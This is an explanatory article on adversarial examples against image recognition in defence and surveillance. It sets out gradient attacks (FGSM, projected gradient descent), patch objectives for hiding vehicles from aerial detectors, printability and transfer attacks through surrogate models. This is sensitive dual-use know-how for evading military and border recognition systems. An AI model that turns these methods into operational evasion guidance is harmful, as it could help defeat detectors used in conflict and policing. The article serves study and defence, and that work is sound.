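# Adversarial examples as a security risk for AI in defence and surveillance

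## What adversarial examples are and where defence and surveillance systems are exposed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The input can be a photograph, a radar image, a sound recording or a piece of text, and researchers call the change a perturbation. In the standard demonstration, a person still sees a school bus in the altered photograph, but the model labels it an ostrich. Armies, border agencies and police forces now use such models to find vehicles in drone video and to match faces, and many of the people they monitor would like the models to fail.

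### Origins

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, trace early adversarial examples to 1988 and to work in 2004 on emails that evaded simple spam filters. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that made the network assign $l$ to $x + r$. On every network they studied, they found a perturbation that a viewer could hardly detect for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a random selection of pictures as ostriches; the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also altered photographs of cars so that a car classifier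 no longer recognised them, which is much closer to a military user's concerns.

The finding was odd because random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed perturbations roughly one-sixteenth that size brought the attacked model's accuracy to zero. Good performance through dust, rain or a cheap lens is therefore poor evidence that a system can resist an opponent who computes the perturbation.

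Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently reached a similar method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper later reposted. They approached the problem from a security perspective, asking how an adversary might evade a classifier already in service.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that such tiny changes matter because deep networks behave much like linear models, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme complexity. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the total rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of input values. No value changes by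 more than $\epsilon$, but the effect grows with $n$. A colour image 224 pixels on a side holds 150,528 values. Shifting each by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, moves the total about as far as shifting 590 of them across their whole range.

Engineers build deep networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues used this near-linearity to derive a fast attack from the model's gradient, and the attack's success supported their explanation of adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work suggesting another explanation, that models rely on image features that predict the label but mean nothing to a human viewer.

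### What the models take in and put out

A classifier scores an image against each label on a fixed list and outputs the label with the highest score. If the only labels are truck, tank and bus, it will label a barn as one of the three unless its designers gave it a way to abstain.

An object detector takes in a whole scene and outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. Many detectors also compute an objectness score, the confidence that a box contains any object at all. An attacker has more to defeat than with a classifier, because a detector may propose several overlapping boxes on the same vehicle, and the vehicle is detected if even one of them remains.

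A face-matching model instead turns a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. Software then measures how close two lists are. At a passport gate, it makes one comparison, between the traveller's face and the passport photo. In a police search, it compares one face with a gallery and returns the nearest candidates, who may not include the right person.

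All of these systems need a confidence threshold, below which the software discards a result. If a detector boxes a truck with a confidence of 0.62 and the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the analyst sees the box. An attacker can remove the box with a perturbation that lowers the score only slightly, to 0.45, even if "truck" is still the model's best guess. The operator can get the truck back by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but the screen will then also show false detections, such as sheds and shadows that score 0.35.

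A high confidence threshold does not reliably filter out attacked inputs, because a network's wrong answers can also have high confidence scores. In one of the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. The network was small by later standards, but people could still read the altered digits easily.

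### How this differs from poisoning, theft and hacking

The attacks described so far, which security researchers call evasion attacks, target a trained model while it is in use and do not alter it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) contrasts them with poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Evading a tank detector requires access only to the tank, while poisoning it requires access to the developer's dataset months before the battle.

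In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data that teach the model to fail whenever a certain mark appears, then displays that mark once the model is in use. In the NIST taxonomy, this is the only attack that requires control during both training and use. A backdoor mark on a vehicle may look just like an adversarial patch, which is a visible pattern computed to mislead a model wherever it appears in view. A developer can look for a backdoor in the supply of training data, but that check doesn't help against a patch, because a patch works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

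Model theft, or extraction, is a breach of secrecy. It causes no wrong output by itself, but a stolen model is ideal for computing adversarial examples. Network intrusion is ordinary hacking, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

Military planners face all of these together. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists theft of model weights, poisoned datasets, blinded or spoofed sensors, severed data relays and physical damage to hardware. Kunertova concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change when a force comes to depend on the system. That seems right for most of her list, but it fits less well for a vehicle painted to fool a recognition system, an attack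 whose closest precedent may be camouflage. Nobody has broken in, no log records an intrusion, and the software is running exactly as its developers built it. Some cryptography comes with security proofs, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An attacker's most common goal in defence is a false negative, where the system misses a real target. The attacker may instead want a false positive, where the system reports a target that isn't there, to draw fire or waste an analyst's time. Against face matching, the attacker may also want a wrong match, where the system accepts an impostor or points to an innocent person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for a NATO air-power centre, gives hypothetical military examples, such as an autonomous weapon that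 mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones or a system that labels an explosive device a rock.

These goals differ in difficulty. Biggio and Roli distinguish error-generic attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, from error-specific attacks, which need a particular label. A crew hiding a launcher succeeds if the system labels it "bus" or "barn" or fails to detect it, while an impostor at a gate has to match one particular person.

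Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know which public design the developer started from but not the final parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interface open to any customer, and report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

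That is true of a commercial service on the internet, but a detector on a reconnaissance drone offers the attacker no such interface. At best, the attacker sees whether the drone turned towards the decoy. This leaves the attacker with two options. One is to compute the pattern on a surrogate model that the attacker owns and rely on transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on the real target. The other is to get hold of the real model, for example through espionage or by capturing a drone, since a drone that runs its model on board carries a copy over enemy ground on every flight.

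An attacker can deliver an adversarial example by changing the pixels after the camera has recorded them, or by changing the physical object before the camera records it. Changing the object is harder, because a printed pattern has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light and the limits of the lens. But this method matters most for military imagery, because an attacker who wants to change the pixels in a drone feed must first get into the data link or the storage behind it, and an intruder with that much access could delete the frame instead.

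Online identity checks differ in that the applicant supplies the picture. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verified benefit claimants for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check, according to Vassilev and colleagues. They mention masks, deepfakes and images or videos of other people. These are impersonations rather than computed perturbations, but both can enter through the picture the applicant supplies.

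Much of the academic literature also requires the perturbation to be too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. Their objection also applies on the battlefield. If only a detector processes the video, a crew can cover its truck in any pattern. If a human analyst also checks the video, the pattern must not look suspicious, but it can still be noticeable.

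Delivery also determines how much an experiment can prove. The results of 2013 and 2014 came from digital tests, in which researchers gave altered files directly to a model. A physical trial, with a printed pattern in front of a real camera, is closer to real use. A real opponent's attack on a system in service is the strongest evidence and the rarest. In one commercial case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

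### Where recognition models are in use

Image analysis is the most established military use of AI. The Pentagon began its Maven project in 2017 and passed the imagery side to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video as part of analysts' regular work. Ukraine uses similar software on drone footage, and UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that it detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. Infrared sensors and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image from echoes collected along a flight path, also produce images for models to label, and the NIST taxonomy puts these in the same class of attack target as ordinary camera images.

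Weapons now use AI recognition too. Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Russia and Ukraine both fly AI-powered drones. Russian drones use AI for tasks including target recognition and route planning, according to Костенко (2026), in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*, who adds, citing the Ukrainian air force, that Ukraine uses AI in automated gun turrets. One speaker in a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, says the AI puts a box around a target a kilometre away that the operator may not have noticed. This is an enthusiastic user's account rather than a measurement of range, but an object detector produces the box, so any errors in the box are the detector's errors.

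Jamming explains much of the demand. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* covers AI that helps drones and missiles recognise targets and correct their course under electronic warfare. When the radio link fails, nobody on the ground can check the image and override the AI's label.

Decision-support systems sit further from the sensor. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to a Pentagon official's remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Speed is part of its appeal. In 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on choosing and dismissing targets, or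 one every 3.6 seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). An adversarial example can affect such a platform indirectly, by causing an error in an upstream detector that the platform then passes on.

Border control is the familiar example in surveillance. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Whitworth explained computer vision by pointing to Global Entry, the American fast lane for pre-approved travellers, where a camera captures the traveller's face for comparison. In police number-plate readers, one model finds the plate, another reads the characters, and a database search determines whether the car is of interest. A single misread character can cause the system to miss a wanted car or flag someone else's.

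Alhajjar warns that defence and security systems cannot count on such attacks being rare, because their opponents have the time, energy and ability to prepare them. Militaries most want to send machines to places too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. He argues from incentives and cites no attack in the field, but his argument fits the fact that a physical attacker must control what the camera will see. A traveller at a passport gate has far less control, because the agency chooses the lighting and the distance, and an officer may be standing nearby.

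## How an adversarial pattern is computed and made to work on a real object

An attacker computes an adversarial example with the same mathematics that engineers use to train a model. Engineers adjust the model's parameters to improve its answers on known images, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the answer worse. The calculation starts the same way for a picture uploaded to an identity check and a pattern to be painted on a truck, although painting adds difficulties.

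### Loss, gradient and signed steps

Both calculations need a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a truck, the loss is 0.11. If the probability drops to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. An attacker who will accept any wrong label looks for a small change to the picture that makes the loss as large as possible.

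The gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each value in the image rises. Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the image and $y$ for the correct label. If the entry for one pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. If the entry is −3, darkening the pixel by the same amount has the same effect. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, whereas testing the pixels one at a time would be very slow.

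The fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from the gradient is called the fast gradient sign method. It keeps only the sign of each entry:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every value in the image moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. The attack ignores the size of each gradient entry because the only limit on the attacker is that no value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Even a pixel with little influence should move the whole way, since changing it doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Against a linear classifier, no other perturbation within the limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon$ at 0.25.

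A deep network is only roughly linear, so a gradient computed at the original image goes out of date as the image changes. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the centre of their work:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

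Here $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the size of each step and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the attacker allows. $\Pi$ is projection, which moves an image outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. With a fixed limit per pixel, projection clips each pixel's change to that limit. Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and each step is 2 levels. A pixel that brightens at every step reaches its limit after four steps, and projection cancels the fifth. Another pixel may brighten twice and then darken because the gradient there changes sign.

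This search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and researchers still use the method as a benchmark. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used it to attack an undefended network that labelled 94.1% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attack cut the network's accuracy to 3.7% with a limit of 3 levels out of 255, and to 0.7% with a limit of 8 levels.

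An attacker who needs a particular wrong label changes the input to reduce the loss for that label, instead of increasing the loss for the correct one. Against an object detector, the attacker can minimise the objectness score until the box disappears.

### A worked example

A linear model small enough to check by hand shows where the damage comes from. Take a grey-scale image of 10,000 pixels, all mid-grey, with a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "vehicle" and a negative total means "no vehicle". If 5,060 weights are positive and 4,940 are negative, the total is 120 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the model reports a vehicle. (A plain grey square is no picture of a vehicle, of course, but it keeps the sums short.)

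The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, so the model now reports no vehicle. Each pixel has changed by about two and a half brightness levels out of 255. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only about 0.01.

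A patch can achieve the same result by changing only 200 pixels, or 2% of the image. The attacker changes each by 0.5, to pure black or pure white depending on the sign of its weight. The shift is 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.0, and the score again falls to −0.4. The changes add up to 100 units of brightness in both cases, but the patch concentrates them in a small, clearly visible area. This makes it practical for a vehicle crew, who can cover part of a roof but can't adjust the surrounding road and trees by 1%.

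### Why such inputs exist

The example also illustrates the near-linearity explanation from 2014. Part of the evidence for it comes from an experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the attack direction and found that the wrong labels filled broad, continuous stretches. Researchers had earlier guessed that adversarial examples were rare pockets scattered among correct answers.

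Near-linearity doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns that are meaningless to people. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks, but ordinary training doesn't require it to learn one. They also acknowledged that linearity did not account for all the mistakes they observed.

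Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the correct label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

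It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps to predict the label on ordinary pictures, but a tiny change to the picture can make it indicate the wrong label. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

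In their main experiment, they perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly, so that an ordinary network gave it a wrong label, and then replaced the correct label with that wrong one. To a person, the pictures looked nearly unchanged but mislabelled, perhaps a dog marked "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on untouched pictures with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, against 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave every picture from one class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently matched the wrong label. The new network still got 43.7% right. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that really do predict the class. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

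If that is correct, a more accurate model trained on the same pictures will not remove the weakness, because the fragile patterns contribute to its accuracy. It also helps explain why an attack can carry over between models that learned from similar data.

Other researchers have disputed what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and so are less strange than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether they are useful at all, reasoning that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

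The predictive-features account by Ilyas and colleagues, who never claimed to have found the only cause, covers strong attacks well but misses many of the weakest ones, as 2026 experiments by Crawford and colleagues show. Crawford's team trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random starting point. If a perturbation also shifted the copies' outputs, it had probably changed a feature that every copy learns from the data. If the copies' outputs hardly changed, the attack had exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network. Attacks of this second kind made up about half of the successful ones when perturbations were limited to 1 brightness level out of 255, but almost none when the limit was 8 levels.

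A newer explanation for adversarial vulnerability is that networks store concepts as overlapping directions, because they have to represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions. This is called superposition, and it means that activating one concept slightly activates others. If 100 unrelated concepts each overlap with "truck" by 0.05, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.0 to the truck reading. Ordinary pictures almost never activate so many at once. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps. Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbations, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. They conclude that superposition is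 enough to make a network vulnerable, though a network can be vulnerable without it.

There is less evidence from realistic networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed in toy models that more overlap makes a network easier to attack, and that training on attacked inputs reduces the overlap. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure, because nobody knows how to adjust the overlap in such a network directly. They also wrote that the field had not agreed on the basic mechanism. The accounts are compatible, and the mislabelled-pictures experiment still seems the strongest single piece of evidence, since it used ordinary photographs and other researchers have reproduced it.

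### From an image file to a printed object

All the attacks so far set the exact value of every pixel. With a real object, the attacker controls only a surface, and the camera produces different pixels each time it or the object moves. Some adversarial examples stop working under such changes. Crawford and colleagues deliberately built perturbations that affected one network but not its copies, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the images. About 86% of the images went back to their correct label. By comparison, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

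Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were among the first to show that an adversarial image could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) reports that classifiers mislabelled the prints under different lighting and orientations. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), describing the same work, notes that changes in viewpoint and surroundings can weaken the effect. A flat print is also an easy case, because the photograph shows the whole adversarial image, including its background.

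Athalye and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, brought the changes in view into the calculation itself. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, looks for a single pattern that works on average over a whole range of conditions:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\,L\big(A(P, x, t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, $x$ is a scene, $t$ is a random combination of angle, scale and lighting, and $A$ places the transformed pattern in the scene. $L$ is now the quantity the attacker wants to minimize, such as a detector's confidence. At each step, the software picks a scene and a transformation at random, inserts the pattern, runs the model and computes the gradient with respect to the pattern. It then adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats the process.

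Averaging the detector's score over several views can change which pattern the method selects. For example, a striped design might lower the score from 0.9 to 0.1 when seen from directly overhead but leave it at 0.9 from the side, while a blotchy design lowers it to 0.4 from both positions. An attacker who optimised for the overhead view alone would choose the stripes. Averaged over the two views, the stripes score 0.5 and the blotches 0.4, so the method selects the blotches. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the blotchy design hides the object from both positions.

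Athalye and colleagues computed a texture for a solid object by treating the rendering of a three-dimensional model as one more transformation. They then made what they describe as the first physical three-dimensional adversarial objects. The best known is a 3D-printed turtle. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports that a classifier labelled it a rifle in most cases, even from different angles.

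Eykholt and colleagues attacked road signs with printed stickers, using an algorithm they called Robust Physical Perturbations, and tested the stickers at varying distances and angles. A road sign is closer to a military target than a toy turtle is, because the attacker can't replace the object and can alter only part of its surface.

Brown and colleagues designed a patch that did not depend on any particular object. They trained it by repeatedly pasting it at a random place in a randomly chosen image, as Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) describe in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. The finished patch worked in scenes that were not used to design it. When they put a printed sticker of it on a table and photographed it, the classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. They did not try to hide the sticker, which worked by being more conspicuous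 to the network than anything else in view.

Brown's result does not carry over directly to surveillance. A conspicuous enough patch can determine the single label a classifier gives an image, but an object detector can still draw one box around the patch and another around the truck beside it. To hide the truck, a pattern must lower the detector's scores for the truck itself, which later patch designs aim to do.

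### The patch objective

The printer also limits the pattern, because it can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Sharif and colleagues, who attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames in 2016, introduced a non-printability score that penalises colours outside a reference set. Most later work used a standard set rather than testing the actual printer. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the printed colours about 46% less vivid on average than requested.

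Shrestha and colleagues then computed patterns using only the colours that the printer had produced. This weakened the attack on some models but strengthened it against three of six models trained to outline vehicles. They tested whether the smaller number of colours or their dullness could explain the gain, and neither did. The particular hues seemed to matter, but the researchers do not establish why.

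Printing, lenses and distance also blur fine detail. In one setting, a decal two metres wide held 256 cells across, but each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. The camera recorded the decal about 36 pixels wide and averaged roughly seven cells into each pixel along every row, so a pattern that depended on single cells would vanish. Designers discourage such patterns with a penalty called total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels and so is larger for rougher textures.

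Woo and Lee combine these parts in one objective for hiding vehicles from an overhead detector. With the averaging written out, it is:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_{j}\, S_j\big(A(P,x,t)\big)\Big] + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

$S_j$ is the objectness score of the $j$-th candidate box. The objective takes the maximum because one high-scoring box is enough to reveal the vehicle. $\mathrm{NPS}$ is the non-printability score and $\mathrm{TV}$ is total variation. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set how much attack strength the designer gives up for printable colours and a smoother texture.

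The smoothness penalty also made the attack itself more effective. In digital tests of one patch layout, Woo and Lee found that a patch computed without the penalty lowered objectness by 33% on average, while one computed with a moderate penalty lowered it by 81%. With a very heavy penalty, the patch faded to an almost uniform colour and the reduction fell to 47%. The patches had not yet been printed, so better printing can't explain the gain. A likely reason is that the software shrank and rotated the patch during training, and resizing blurs fine detail much as a lens does.

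Deciding which conditions to average over is harder. Woo and Lee added simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of brightness to the training, and concluded that this weakened the attack. For a patch on the vehicle's roof, the average reduction in objectness did drop, from 73% to 54%. But the patch trained with weather was stronger when measured by mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for detectors that counts both correct boxes and correct labels. The detector scored 56.2% on clean images, 6.0% against the patch trained without weather and 4.1% against the patch trained with it. The same reversal appears in both of the other layouts they tried. An attacker cares whether the detector still draws the box, so these figures don't support leaving weather out of the training.

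Averaging also weakens a pattern. Shrestha and colleagues measured this effect in a computer-rendered city, against a model that labels every pixel of an aerial image. Patterns computed for a single frame each, with no limits on colour, made the model miss 47.0% of the vehicle pixels they did not cover. A single pattern designed for every vehicle and view removed 6.5% of those pixels in the same frames, or 3.0% when it also had to be printable. The printable decal still made the model miss some vehicles, but mostly by suppressing the pixels directly underneath it. A picture of a vehicle vanishing around a small patch may therefore show a pattern computed for that picture alone.

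### Cameras, distance and angle

Every camera processes its own images, for example by correcting colours, sharpening edges and compressing the file. Woo and Lee cite 2024 work by Wei and colleagues, which found that differences in this processing strongly affect how reliably a patch works. An attacker who doesn't know which camera a drone carries would also have to average over different cameras when computing the patch, which would presumably weaken it.

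Shrestha and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures on distance and angle, again from the rendered city, where they knew the camera's exact position. They counted a success when the model detected the vehicle in the clean image but missed it with the decal on. The decal succeeded in 28.9% of views within 10 degrees of straight down, 7.4% between 30 and 40 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. Height mattered even more. In views from almost directly overhead, the success rate was 69.1% below 30 metres, 18.2% between 30 and 40 metres, and 3.6% above 50 metres. Time of day made less difference, with rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

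These figures come from testing one decal on three vehicles, against one model to which the attackers had full access. The attackers computed the decal only for views within 8 degrees of vertical, so some of the decline with angle results from that choice. The heights are for the simulated wide-angle camera, in which a two-metre decal spans about 57 pixels from 25 metres up and about 24 from 60 metres. A drone with a longer lens would record the same detail from much higher, so the number of pixels on the decal is a better guide to its effect than the height.

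Shrestha and colleagues found that optimising a decal had almost no effect on the four object detectors they tried. They compared each optimised decal with an ordinary decal of the same size, which caused some misses simply by being there. Optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points to the miss rate.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model cars and photographed the cars with and without it. In 21 of the 24 pairs of photographs, the camera's distance scaled up to a height in the simulated range, and the detector found the car every time. The decal could still be effective at those heights, because an attack that works 13.3% of the time would fail 21 times in a row about once in 20 attempts. The decal worked only once, from a closer position equivalent to a height below 19 metres, which is consistent with the simulated decline with distance. They warn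 against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors.

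## Why an attack built on one model works on another

Few outsiders will have a copy of a defence ministry's vehicle detector to compute gradients from. But they can design an attack on a surrogate model that does roughly the same job, and the real detector sometimes makes the same mistake. How often this happens depends on how similar the two models are and whether the attacker can test the result.

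### From surrogate to target

The attacker downloads a public model, or trains one on any suitable pictures available, and runs the usual optimisation on this surrogate until it gives a wrong answer. The calculation doesn't use the target system at all. The attacker then presents the finished pattern, unchanged, to the target. The two models can be of different kinds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, could each serve as a surrogate for every other technique studied except decision trees.

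An attack is more likely to fool the surrogate model it was built on than another model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested digital attacks computed on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, against other classifiers, including vision transformers. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while vision transformers cut the image into tiles and compare every tile with every other. With changes limited to 16 brightness levels out of 255, a basic many-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. It fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 36.5%, and the transformer ViT on only 7.5%.

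A single step of the fast gradient sign method did worse than several steps on ResNet-50, at 49.2%, but better on the other two models, at 54.6% and 11.9%. The extra steps had evidently fitted the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Researchers have since found many ways to limit this overfitting, such as randomly resizing the image at each step or averaging the gradient over nearby images. The best method in the benchmark reached 90.6% on ViT with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. Many other methods did no better than older ones that their inventors had not compared them with.

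These rates count any wrong label as a success. When the attacker needed one particular label, the method with the best average succeeded 41.5% of the time on ViT.

### Several surrogates

Attacking several models at once is another way to avoid overfitting. A small calculation shows why it helps. Suppose every model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that all the private parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared part. If the attacker averages the gradients of $T$ surrogates, the shared part keeps its length, but the private part shrinks to $3/\sqrt{T}$. The similarity between this average and the gradient of an unseen model of the same kind is then

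$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{1 + 9/T}}$$

where 1 would be a perfect match. One surrogate gives 0.10, four give 0.18 and 64 give 0.30. More surrogates cannot raise it above 0.32, because the attacker never learns the target's private part.

Real models show a similar gain. When Wang and colleagues built one standard attack on four convolutional networks instead of ResNet-50, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. Both targets are transformers, a different architecture from the four surrogates.

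Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 surrogates and demanded a particular wrong label. The success rate followed a simple rule:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Here $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 adds no more than going from one to two. The rule must stop holding before 100%. Such attacks also worked on commercial models that answer questions about images.

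This result is limited as evidence about secret systems for two reasons. All the classifiers, surrogates and targets alike, had learned from ImageNet, the same public collection of photographs. Also, when Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of many models, the gradients cancelled almost completely and the attack stalled, so they had to use an optimiser that favours directions on which the models agree. They guess that the gradients of ordinary models point in largely random directions, which would make the shared part smaller than the calculation above assumes.

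### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who can submit inputs to the target can use its outputs to build a better surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) to a digit classifier hosted by the online service MetaMind. They had uploaded the training data themselves, but the service kept the model hidden and returned only labels.

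Researchers drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's classifier label them, and trained a surrogate model on the labels. They then shifted each image slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, and had the shifted images labelled too. These images were the most useful for training the surrogate to locate the boundary between two digits. Random noise images had been useless for training. The collection doubled with each round, reaching 6,400 images after six.

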